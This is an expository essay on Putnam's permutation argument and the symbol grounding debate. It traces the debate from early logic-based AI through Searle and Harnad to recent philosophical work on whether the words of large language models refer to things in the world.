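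He makes the point without mentioning picking things. Some functions do make an ideal theory true, but it doesn't follow that the theory is true. Suppose it contains the sentence "The total number of dinosaurs was a multiple of 17". A function might make this sentence true by assigning something other than dinosaurs to "dinosaur". If every function that makes the theory true has some such defect, the theory is false. For sentences of our own language, "true" does not mean "true under some interpretation". So an ideal theory can be false, which is the claim Putnam had set out to undermine.

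Putnam's argument applies to anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language, since the evidence may leave them with many acceptable interpretations. In van Fraassen's view, the paradox appears only when we treat our own language as if it were one of those recordings.

Van Fraassen calls "'Cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. An English speaker cannot coherently deny it, although it is not a necessary truth, since English might have developed so that "cat" denoted gnats. Similarly, nobody can sensibly say "It is snowing in Peking and I do not believe that it is", even though this is often true of someone. Van Fraassen imagines Piet, a Dutch speaker learning English, who asks in Dutch whether "cat" is a word for cats. This is a real question that Piet has to investigate. Translated into English, it becomes a question that Jane, his English informant, can only answer with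 "yes". Van Fraassen thinks philosophers who worry about whether "cat" really refers to cats have confused Jane's question with Piet's.

Van Fraassen also rejects the question that led Lewis from the Jack the Ripper example to natural properties. Lewis asked where the older part of a language got its reference if new words get theirs from old ones. Van Fraassen answers that a good theory of how languages grow would cover every stage, including the earliest, and leave nothing more to explain. He thinks empirical science should explain how our ancestors came to use words successfully.

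This is a convincing answer to someone who doubts whether her own word "cat" refers to cats, because she has to use the word to state the doubt. But some people also want to know why Jane's use of "cat" is about cats and a parrot's is not, which this answer doesn't explain. They can ask that in plain English without doubting what "cat" denotes. Van Fraassen leaves such questions to science, and a scientific answer would probably mention how cats have affected Jane. The question of what a computer program's symbols refer to needs the same kind of answer, because those symbols belong to someone else's language, if they belong to a language at all.

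## Early arguments about whether a program's symbols refer

For decades, many researchers in artificial intelligence tried to give programs knowledge by writing it as sentences of logic. A program might store the formula On(cup, table), with axioms from which it could derive that the cup will fall if somebody takes the table away. The program handles these strings the same way whether or not "cup" stands for cups, so the researchers faced the question Frege had put to Hilbert, whether the axioms settle what their terms are about.

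### Hayes's dense axioms

In his "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978, the computer scientist Patrick Hayes proposed that a committee write down what ordinary people know about the physical world, preferably in first-order logic. Each member would take a cluster of concepts, such as liquids or support, and the committee would meet occasionally to fit the pieces together. Hayes did not want anyone to build a program at this stage, because he thought a working program tempts people to believe that the knowledge in it must be roughly right.

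*The Naive Physics Perplex* (Davis, 1998) shows how much people know about everyday physics. In one example, a gardener ties a plant to a stake to protect it from the wind. Anyone who understands this can also say what would happen if the gardener used a cobweb instead of string, or only stood the stake on the ground. Davis wrote that nobody then knew how to represent the knowledge behind such answers.

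Hayes wanted the axioms to be dense, with many facts for each concept. He objected to sparse ones "since they do not pin down exactly enough the meanings of the tokens" (the symbols). Suppose we say only that nothing is above itself, and that if one thing is above a second and the second is above a third, the first is above the third. "Above" could then mean "older than". If we add that a cup on a table is above the table, "older than" no longer fits, because some cups are newer than their tables. Hayes hoped that enough axioms of this kind would leave only models that resemble the everyday world.

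The Löwenheim-Skolem and compactness theorems weaken this hope only somewhat. If the axioms describe infinitely many places, they have models with countably many places and models with uncountably many. If they put no limit on the height of a stack of blocks, some model contains a single stack with more blocks than any finite number. Hayes could accept such models, since they resemble the everyday world in most ways that matter to someone carrying a cup.

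The permutation argument is more serious, because additional axioms do not weaken it. We can copy any model onto another set with the same number of objects, so even the densest theory of liquids has a model in which "water" is true of certain numbers. That model has the structure of the everyday world, but nothing in it is wet. The axiom about cups and tables excluded "older than" only because "cup", "table" and "on" kept their meanings. A dense theory therefore rules out misreadings of one word at a time, which are the ones a programmer is most likely to make by accident, but not misreadings that change every word together.

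### McDermott's robot and the rice pudding

In 1983 Hayes was named to a conference panel called *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols*, along with the philosopher Aaron Sloman and the computer scientists Drew McDermott, William Woods and Brian Cantwell Smith. Woods had worked on procedural semantics, the account of understanding that Putnam had taken up in his 1980 discussion of the mind as a computer.

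McDermott began his statement with a common feeling. People think that they do more than hold a theory about somebody named Reagan, because they know who the name refers to. But a robot has nothing inside it to connect the name to. McDermott described a robot as a formal system joined to the world by sensors and by effectors, the parts that carry out actions. It works because its symbols have an interpretation that meets three conditions:

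- **Input soundness.** The expressions that the sensors create are usually true.
- **Inferential soundness.** The system tends to derive true expressions from true ones.
- **Output soundness.** The effectors tend to perform the action that the interpretation assigns to the expression they receive.

When a car approaches, for example, the sensors create (CAR-COMING), the system derives (SHOULD-DO (JUMP)), and the robot jumps. McDermott knew that any interesting system has infinitely many models. In one of them (CAR-COMING) means "Rice pudding present", but this interpretation fails the test, because the sensors create the expression when there is a car and no pudding.

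He added that the interpretation plays no part in how the robot works. Anything in the robot that held the meanings of its symbols would be either another formal system, whose symbols would also need interpretation, or something mystical. This anticipates Lewis's reply to Putnam by a year. The robot doesn't have to store a sentence about input soundness, because that condition holds or fails regardless of what the robot has stored.

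The conditions still exclude less than McDermott needed, because two of them depend only on whether whole expressions are true. Suppose the robot's expression is (COMING C17), where C17 names a particular car. We pair every car with its own cherry, let C17 name that car's cherry, and let COMING be true of a cherry whenever its car is coming. The expression is true in the same circumstances as before, so the new interpretation meets those two conditions wherever the old one did. Output soundness ties JUMP to jumping but does not help with C17. McDermott expected "lots of unimportant variants" of the sound interpretation and set them aside. They are unimportant to an engineer, who can predict the robot's behaviour equally well with any of them, but they matter a great deal to the question of what C17 refers to.

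The word "usually" causes a different problem. Suppose the robot sometimes takes a large dog in fog for a car. If (CAR-COMING) means "a car, or a large dog in fog, is coming", the robot is not wrong about the dog, and its sensors are right more often than on the intended reading. We could object that this reading makes the inference less sound, because nobody needs to jump out of the way of a dog, but that objection works only if SHOULD-DO already has its meaning.

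McDermott thought the feeling of knowing directly whom one is talking about was an illusion. He imagined a castaway who returns after twenty years and hears everyone blaming somebody called Reagan. The castaway collects facts, sees Reagan on television, and eventually feels that he knows who Reagan is. According to McDermott, the castaway has only accumulated information, and there is no definite point at which he becomes acquainted with the man.

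### Sloman's tethers

In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman argued that even simple computers attach meanings to some symbols. When a program uses a memory address, the machine acts on the location at that address, so the address refers to the location for the machine itself, whatever people think it means. Putnam had also allowed that a program can refer to what is inside the computer. The difficulty is explaining how its symbols could refer to anything outside the computer.

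Sloman argued that axioms partly define their terms by limiting the possible models, and that causal links to sensors and effectors limit the models further, though not every symbol needs its own link. He compared a machine that has cameras, mechanical arms and a text terminal with one that has only the terminal and runs the same program without the parts that operate the cameras and arms. He thought the second machine could think about the same world, like a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen. The people who type to it link it to that world. He held that a thinker with no link at all could have thoughts about some possible world that fits its theory, but not about actual things such as the Tower of London.

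He also found an ambiguity that the permutation argument does not cover, since permutations do not change the meanings of logical words. A computer's "and" operation gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. In the manual, 1 means "true". But if 0 means "true", the same operation gives "true" whenever at least one input is "true", which makes it "or". If we reinterpret the other operations in the same way, nothing in the formal manipulations favours the manual's reading. Sloman tried to distinguish "true" from "false" by what a machine does with its stored sentences. True beliefs are generally the ones that let it satisfy its desires by planning, although a true belief combined with a false one can lead to disaster.

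Sloman (2002), in *Getting meaning off the ground*, called his view symbol tethering. His main example is a set of axioms on which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. It also includes names for three points and three lines, where L1 joins P1 and P2, L2 joins P2 and P3, and L3 joins P3 and P1. The corners and sides of a triangle satisfy these axioms. The axioms still hold if "point" applies to the sides and "line" to the corners, because any two sides share one corner just as any two corners share one side.

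A triangle allows twelve readings. The names run in a cycle, P1, L1, P2, L2, P3, L3 and back to P1, and a reading must give neighbouring names to neighbouring parts. P1 can name any of the six corners and sides, and L1 can then name either part next to it, which settles the remaining names. If we link P1 to a particular corner, two readings remain, which differ by exchanging P2 with P3 and L1 with L3. If we also link P2 to another corner, only one remains, so two links fix all six names, as well as what "point" and "line" are true of.

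This count assumes that all the names refer to parts of the triangle and that "joins" stands for the relation between a side and its two ends. If the meaning of "joins" is also open, P3 can name a cherry even if P1 and P2 are fixed, as long as we reinterpret "joins" to match. Similarly, the reference of "electron" was still open in Putnam's argument after he had fixed the reference of all the words for observable things. Sloman accepted that causal links reduce ambiguity but never remove it completely. This did not alarm him, because he thought that scientific concepts also remain partly indeterminate, which leaves room for them to develop.

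### Harnad's dictionary

This difficulty is usually called the symbol grounding problem, a name that comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who described it in a 1990 paper. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where looking up one string of characters leads only to others. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because they know what people tend to write about. Harnad thought that nobody could learn a *first* language this way, and that a program consisting only of symbols and rules is in the same position.

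In Harnad's solution, a system must first be able to tell objects apart by the patterns they project onto its sensors. It must then learn which features of those patterns reliably separate horses, for example, from everything it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this learning. The word "horse" becomes the name of the category the network detects. If "stripes" is grounded in the same way, the system can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

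Harnad therefore agreed with Sloman that most words do not need a link of their own, but they disagreed about whether symbols mean anything before there are any links. Harnad thought they did not, and that the only route from the senses to symbols was "from the ground up". Sloman replied that the structure of a theory already gives its symbols an incomplete meaning, which links then make more definite. He regarded grounding as a revival of an old mistake, the doctrine that every simple concept comes from experience of its instances. That doctrine does not easily explain the unobservable things that physicists talk about, or the word "not", although Harnad did add a few logical words to his grounded ones. Sloman also pointed out that people blind from birth talk freely about colours, and suggested that they understand most of what colour words mean from what they know about surfaces.

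The theorems support Harnad's view that a set of symbols without links to the world does not single out any objects, but also Sloman's view that such a set has some content, since axioms exclude some structures. The blind person is a good example of tethering, but not of meaning without links, because she can touch surfaces and talk to people who see colours.

Harnad's detectors do not fully explain reference either. He allowed that people might first apply the word "gold" to fool's gold, later discover their mistake, and still have been trying to pick out gold all along. If so, the features they first detected did not determine what "gold" referred to, and something else must have done so.

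### Putnam's ant

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that a machine could talk perfectly and refer to nothing. He began with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no intention of drawing anyone, so the track does not depict him. The track would not refer to him either if it happened to have the shape of his name.

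The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed testing whether a machine thinks by exchanging typed messages with it and seeing whether we can tell it from a person. Putnam asked whether a similar conversation could show that a machine refers to the same things as we do. He imagined a machine that talks very well about apples but has no sense organs and can act only by producing text. People have rules, or at least habits, that lead from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and from deciding to buy apples to buying some. The machine has only rules that lead from words to other words. If we connected two such machines, they could go on chatting about apples even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that their talk has no more to do with apples than the ant's track has with Churchill. It appears to refer because we can interpret it by our own conventions.

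The machine has some connection to apples, because the people who programmed it had seen them. Putnam thought this connection was too weak, since the machine would say the same things even if apples no longer existed. Sloman's second machine, which has only a text terminal, is a harder case, because people can tell it that the apple harvest has failed and it can change its beliefs. The two philosophers would probably agree that a machine needs to be sensitive to the world, but Sloman thinks it can gain this sensitivity through other speakers. The same disagreement recurs with language models.

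Putnam's claim that reference requires causal connections is compatible with his claim that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory", because he can say that such connections are necessary without saying that they are enough to pick out one correct interpretation. He relied heavily on the requirement when he argued that people who had always been brains in a vat could not refer to real vats, and so would be wrong if they said "We are brains in a vat". Readers who find this conclusion unbelievable have a reason to doubt that the requirement is as strict as he thought.

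### Searle's room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to identify the characters that come in, only by their shape, and to choose which ones to hand out in response. Chinese readers outside receive sensible answers, but he understands no Chinese. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, restates the argument with two premises. The first is that manipulating symbols by their form is not enough for a system to acquire meaning, and the second is that a computer does nothing else. The conclusion is that a computer will not acquire meaning. Searle's story supports the first premise, because he does everything the program requires and still does not understand Chinese.

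Searle's Chinese room argument uses no theorem about models, and it concerns understanding, whereas Putnam's argument concerns reference. The readers outside the room know what the characters refer to. Even if a proof showed that the characters had only one possible interpretation, Searle, inside the room, would still not understand them. Putnam's permutation argument applies to the English rules as well as to the Chinese text, but that is no reason to think that Searle doesn't understand English.

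Many critics have replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Müller agrees that Searle's story does not rule this out, but thinks the critics still have to explain how the system could understand. Searle also considered adding cameras and microphones, and answered that their signals would reach the man as more uninterpreted symbols. Putnam treats causal theories in a similar way, but Lewis's reply does not help here, because even if a camera really connects the symbols to cars, whatever the man knows about it, he still will not understand them.

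Sloman agreed with Searle that behaviour alone does not show understanding. An enormous table of prepared answers could pass any particular test and fail at the next unexpected question. But he denied that there is a sharp line between understanding and not understanding, and proposed studying which of the many abilities involved in understanding a given machine has.

The roboticist Luc Steels announced in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. He meant that researchers could build robots with bodies and sensors that develop symbols and use them to communicate about their surroundings, without human help during the experiment. Müller objected that the programmers had defined what counted as successful communication, and that a model of lactation does not produce milk. He proposed separating the ability to use symbols meaningfully, which engineers can hope to explain and reproduce,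 from the experience of understanding, which belongs to the problem of consciousness. On this view, Steels's robots are evidence about the ability but do not answer Searle's question about understanding.

### Lakoff and the linguists

The linguist George Lakoff used Putnam's argument against the view that the mind works like a computer. In *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), he attacked the idea that thought consists of manipulating abstract symbols that get their meaning by corresponding to things in the world. He also attacked model-theoretic semantics, in which linguists assign objects and sets to words and derive the conditions under which sentences are true. Abbott and Hauser quote his summary: "Meaningless structures cannot give meaning to meaningless symbols".

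Lakoff held that a theory of meaning must not allow the meanings of a sentence's parts to change without changing the meaning of the whole. Putnam's "A cat\* is on a mat\*" violates this requirement because it is true in the same situations as the ordinary sentence. Even the slight indeterminacy that Lewis accepted would violate it, so Lakoff did not need Putnam's most extreme interpretations.

Abbott and Hauser reply that ordinary language violates the requirement too. "The woman sold a car to the man" and "The man bought a car from the woman" are true in the same situations, although "sold" and "bought" differ in meaning. They are right that this refutes the requirement as Lakoff stated it, for a theory that equates a sentence's meaning with the conditions under which it is true. Their more fundamental reply is that model-theoretic semantics starts from words that already refer and works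 out what this implies for sentences. It doesn't explain how the words came to refer, just as the theory of evolution doesn't explain how life began.

This defends the linguists, who study languages that people already speak. It is less helpful to anyone who hopes to give a program's symbols meaning by specifying a model for them. Other people can learn from the specification what the programmer means by "cup", but something else has to connect the symbol to cups if it is to refer to them for the program as well.

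## Whether models trained on text can refer

In the basic form of training, a language model takes in and produces only text, and nobody tells it what its symbols stand for. Engineers start with a neural network whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, are random. They feed it passages of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next and changes the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After many repetitions, the network can continue almost any text fluently.

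Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as the marks, sounds or bytes in which language appears, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker wants to communicate.

Their best-known example has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and talking by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, with replies much like those B would have sent. But when A writes about coconuts, the octopus cannot connect the word with coconuts. If somebody put a coconut in front of it among other objects, it would not know which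 one A had been writing about. The octopus is in much the same position as the learner with Harnad's Chinese dictionary, or Putnam's machine that chats about apples.

### The argument from strings

Bender and Koller did not use model theory, but the permutation argument suggests an exact version of their doubt. This is a reconstruction, not an argument they gave:

1. The training of a text-only model depends only on the strings in its training data.
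2. Reinterpreting the words leaves the strings unchanged.
3. So training cannot favour one interpretation of the words over another.
4. Nothing except training could settle what the model's words refer to.
5. So the model's words have no determinate reference.

Step 1 is accurate for training by next-token prediction. Each change to the parameters depends on the network's prediction and on the token that came next. If "cat" had always meant cherries but the text had been identical, training from the same random starting numbers would have produced the same model.

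The argument would be weak without a theorem to support step 2, even though the step seems obvious. People often write things because they believe them, so what they write is evidence of what their words mean. If "cat" meant cherries and every other word kept its meaning, hardly anyone would write that cats chase mice, so a clever reader could dismiss that interpretation. The permutation argument removes this evidence, because reinterpreting all the words together can preserve every sentence's truth value in every possible situation. Truthful people who used the new meanings could therefore have written exactly the same books.

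The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem does not apply directly to language models, because it concerns sets of first-order sentences. A language model is trained on text that includes questions, jokes and contradictions, and it learns probabilities for continuations. We could collect the sentences it rates as very probable, but some would almost certainly contradict others, and no interpretation makes contradictory sentences all true. The permutation argument doesn't require consistency. It starts from the interpretation that English speakers use and converts it into another, under which the true sentences in the data stay true and the false ones stay false.

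### Learning which expressions are equal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, proved theorems about a related question. They studied assertions, such as a line in a computer program which checks that two expressions have the same value. Their learner may ask, as often as it likes, whether two expressions are equal in a given context, which is more help than a fixed collection of text gives. It must then represent each expression so that the representations are enough to tell which expressions are equal. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

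If each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can succeed. It goes through all expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first expression equal to it, so "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" get the same representation.

When values vary with context, emulation can be impossible for any program. In one toy language, the word "low" is true in the context of a number n if n is below a certain limit. Some versions of the language have no limit, so "low" is always true. A learner of such a version can ask about only finitely many numbers, and the answer is always "true". A version whose limit lies above all those numbers would give the same answers, so the learner would represent "low" identically in both versions, although its values differ for larger numbers.

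Merrill and colleagues concluded that assertions do not provide enough information to emulate meaning fully. They proved that success cannot be guaranteed for a whole class of languages, which does not tell us how close a model can come with English. A person who could test only finitely many numbers would also fail to find out whether "low" has a limit. Where emulation succeeds, the learner has discovered which expressions are equal but not which objects they stand for, since permuting the objects preserves all the equalities. These theorems are about how much structure a learner can recover from text, and the permutation argument would still apply to a learner that had recovered all of it.

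Few people would dispute steps 1 to 3 of the argument from strings, but step 4 is controversial. It assumes that only training could settle reference.

### Reference inherited from writers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reject step 4 because text has a history. They adapt Putnam's ant example. At a picnic, you see that ants have formed a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a short article consisting of that one claim. The claim is false, because Gödel proved incompleteness, so the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Even so, Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, while the ants have said nothing about anyone.

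Luke knows too little for his knowledge to explain this difference. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that his use of the name goes back, through the article and earlier writers, to Peano himself. They also use Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet that looks exactly like ours but has a different liquid, XYZ, in its lakes. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there because those were the liquids each group had dealt with.

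Twin Earth closely parallels the argument from strings. Earth and Twin Earth could have produced identical libraries, and training on either would give identical parameters. If reference depends on history, "water" in one model's output refers to H₂O and in the other's to XYZ. Neither the training process nor the model can detect the difference, but this doesn't affect what the words refer to, just as Luke's inability to tell Peano from Gödel doesn't affect whom he refers to. This is an instance of Lewis's distinction between conforming to a constraint and stating it.

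Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that many of the expressions current models produce refer to the same things as when people use them. He makes the case first for proper names, then for a wider class he calls paradigm terms. He assumes that language models have no mental states and asks only what the words refer to, not what a model might intend by them.

On Kripke's account, however, a speaker who passes on a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Replying to Mandelkern and Linzen in *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that history alone cannot replace such intentions because it connects a word to too many things. Whenever people used "water" in the presence of H₂O, oxygen was present too. The word's history therefore leads back to both and does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

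Ostertag considers whether "water" might refer to H₂O because ordinary speakers defer to chemists and chemists use the word only for pure samples. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, and even in the laboratory they mean slightly different things by it in different experiments. Speakers would have to defer to the right class of uses, and Ostertag doubts that they could without the beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to avoid requiring.

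He is right that history by itself does not single out H₂O. But neither does an intention to use "water" as one's parents did, since that intention only passes on whatever they referred to. The objection counts against the claim that history explains reference, but much less against the claim that a model can inherit reference, because whatever singled out H₂O for human speakers did so before their writing reached the model.

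It remains unclear whether passing on reference requires an intention. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if the model can have such intentions, or if speakers don't need them, but he doubts both. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open. They note that small children refer successfully without thinking about reference, and warn against expecting more of models than of children. Koch argues that reference does not require any intentions that models lack. He opposes Mallory, who holds that a model's output is not really meaningful but that treating it as meaningful is a useful fiction.

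In one of Kripke's examples, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, so he does not pass on the old reference. Ordinary speakers avoid this because they intend to keep using the name as others do. Training has part of the same effect on a model, since the model's predictions get worse whenever its use of "Napoleon" drifts away from that of its sources. This gives some support to Koch's proposal that the training mechanism itself sustains reference, although a critic can reply that imitating how people use a name is not the same as using it.

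Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think the inheritance argument covers only names and words for natural kinds. The word "democracy" cannot be traced to an object that somebody once named. "Here" refers to the speaker's location, and it is unclear where a language model is. Their more basic objection draws on the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1950 that people refer and words do not. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' pattern are both just marks that prompt a reader to make inferences.

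Baggio and Murphy still want to say that a model's output can be about something. If a model writes a biography of Peano and gets his university wrong, readers need to be able to call that false. Baggio and Murphy suggest saying that the text is about Peano, as it would be if a person had written it, although the model does not refer to him. This concedes much of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted, because Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model does. The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call "reference".

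Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts inherited reference but says it explains too little. A causal chain may connect the word "Paris" to a city, but it doesn't explain how a model keeps Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas, or brings up the right facts about each. To explain that, we have to look at how the model's internal states relate to one another.

### Meaning as conceptual role

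Some theorists think these relations are all that matters. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that meaning requires reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although there cannot be one. They also know what a postage stamp is without having considered everything that could be one, such as a glass stamp, a stamp too small to see, or one that exists only online. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

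On this account, the meaning of "stamp" lies in its conceptual role, that is, its relations to "pay", "letter" and "deliver". Similarly, most people who know that force equals mass times acceleration understand something by the equation, though they cannot say much about what force ultimately is. A model that has learned such relations has learned part of the meaning of the words. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as a further aspect of meaning that matters for some words and not for others. The octopus has some parts of the role of "coconut" but lacks others, such as what coconuts look like.

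They argue that text can reveal these roles because human thought produced it, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. How much a particular model has recovered is an empirical question that nobody can answer just by pointing out that the model was trained on text. The argument is a good reply to Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on text has no way of learning meaning, provided that meaning includes conceptual role.

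The view that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts does not answer the argument from strings. Piantadosi and Hill go further and say that the right relations allow one to determine what a concept refers to. This is true of "stamp" only because "letter" and "pay" already refer to something. A permutation changes what the concepts refer to while leaving every relation between them the same.

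Conceptual role works best for logical words, which permutations do not affect. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" if it combines with the symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way. But Sloman points out that "and" becomes "or" if we exchange "true" and "false", so some ambiguity remains. To remove the ambiguity, we need to know which of the two symbols marks the sentences that the system accepts and acts on.

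A defender of conceptual role semantics can accept all this and say that understanding does not depend on unique reference. That is easy to believe for words like "justice" but less plausible for "coconut", because a person who could talk about coconuts but never recognise one would seem to be missing something important.

### When a model uses a structure

Some researchers hope to get from relations to reference by finding a match between a model's internal states and something in the world. Anders Søgaard offers such matches in answer to Bender and Koller. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites Newman's objection and points out that such matches are easy to find. The distances between states of a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that would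 not make the frog's brain represent the asteroids.

Williams argues that a match between a relation inside a system and one outside it can help to fix what the system represents only if the system exploits the match. First, the system's processing must respond to the internal relation. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, but nothing in the brain reacts to these differences, so they represent nothing. Second, the system must succeed at its task because the two relations match. A frog's success at catching flies does not depend on any match with asteroids, so such a match would not help to fix what the frog represents.

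There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At a certain stage, the model adds a list of numbers to its internal state, and its answer changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while the model was processing other countries, the answer tended to change in the same way, from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Adding the list had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is evidently more complicated.

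The second condition is harder to test because patterns in language partly match patterns in the world. Words for similar colours occur in similar sentences, so a model whose states match the pattern of word use will also match the similarities among the colours. Its success may be due only to the match with word use.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and a language model still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people will write next, because most people still write "Warsaw". Williams looks to the model's training history to determine which task it has, much as biologists look at evolution to decide what an organ is for.

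### Selection during training

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) also take this approach in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which restates Harnad's problem for vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model computes with. They distinguish relational grounding, a word's place among other words, from referential grounding, its connection to something in the world. Their account of referential grounding draws on theories of how brain states represent things, and it has two conditions.

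The first condition is that the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Language models meet this condition indirectly, since people who deal with the world wrote their training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

The second condition is that the state must have the function of carrying this information. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because hearts exist today as a result of pumping it in the past. Certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured them for detecting edges. Having a function makes error possible. When one of these neurons responds to an edge that is not there, as in some optical illusions, it misrepresents the scene.

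Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's states such functions. They rely mainly on a later stage of training, because the obvious function, predicting the next token, concerns only language. In the later stage, developers show people pairs of answers, record which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. If the raters prefer accurate answers, the adjustment strengthens internal states that help the model get the facts right. These states then have the function of tracking facts, even if the model still makes mistakes.

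More tentatively, they argue that predicting tokens can sometimes be enough for a model to refer. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode which squares each player holds. When researchers changed one piece in this internal record, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. This shows that prediction can lead a network to track something that no single token mentions. But the position on the board follows from the list of moves, so the network needed no connection to a physical board. The example is therefore good evidence that a network recovers structure, but weak evidence that it refers to anything outside the text.

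The account also implies that a network's history matters more than its parameters. Suppose a network's random starting parameters happened to match those of a fully trained model exactly. It would write the same essays, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would not represent anything, because nothing selected them. Anyone who thinks meaning is only conceptual role has to disagree, since the two networks have the same internal relations.

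Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a relatively minor procedure such as tuning could give a model a connection to the world, when most of the model's abilities come from earlier training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and reference are separate matters, since very simple organisms have states that represent things. They also note that tuning has become more central to what models can do, which weakens the objection somewhat.

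A more serious objection is that tuning may select for the wrong thing. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that next-token training makes internal states represent which words occur together, and that tuning then redirects them towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly argues that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from the human raters.

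In Williams's example, raters who had not yet heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw", and the model would learn to say it. The rater's approval strengthens an internal state, and that approval depends on what the rater believes, whether or not it is true. The defender can answer that the raters first came to believe Warsaw was the capital because it was, so the facts explain their approval too. This is reasonable for capitals, where people are nearly always right, but much less convincing for questions on which raters share a mistake, because there the training selects for the mistake.

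Some training does not depend on opinion, however. If developers reward a model for writing programs that pass their tests, the reward depends on how a computer behaves, whatever anyone believes about the programs. Even Putnam allowed that a program could refer to what is inside the computer. The doubts about selection are therefore strongest for models tuned only on human judgements.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside traditional worries about whether content is fully determinate, which they think are misguided for a scientific theory. Their account rules out Putnam's interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries, since cherries played no part in the success of the states behind the word. It is less clear whether the account can also distinguish water from H₂O mixed with a few impurities, but brains are probably no better off.

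### The same argument about people

An argument like the one from strings applies to human beings. What a child learns depends only on her inborn makeup and the signals that reach her brain. Reinterpreting her words does not change these signals. So her learning cannot determine which interpretation is correct, and if nothing else can, her words have no determinate reference. The argument also applies to a robot with cameras and hands, since its software receives only numbers from them.

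Putnam's permutation argument applies to any theory, body of evidence or record of signals. He aimed it at human language, but the same proof works for a machine, so it cannot by itself show that a machine lacks something people have. Anyone who accepts the argument about language models but rejects it about children needs a reason that the theorem does not provide. Giving a robot cameras does not avoid the problem, because an interpretation that permutes what the words refer to can fit the camera signals too.

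One might answer that a person's evidence consists of cats and cows, whereas a text-only model's evidence consists of strings. In Putnam's construction, words for observable things kept their reference because he put the things themselves into the interpretation. But the natural reason to count the cow, and not just the signal in the optic nerve, as part of a person's evidence is that the cow caused the signal. If causes count as evidence, then cows are part of a language model's evidence too, because they are among the causes of what people write about cows.

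People and text-only models therefore differ in their causal contact with things. People see cows and milk them, while a text-only model is connected to cows only through people who have done these things or read about them. This difference is large, and we don't need a theorem of model theory to state it. Bender and Koller's octopus illustrates the same difference, so the parity between people and machines undermines the reconstructed argument more than it does their example.

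Researchers still disagree about whether indirect contact is enough for reference. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and over time he learns to send messages with it. Most people would say that when Izzy writes about Peano he refers to Peano, although his contact with the world is no more direct than a language model's.

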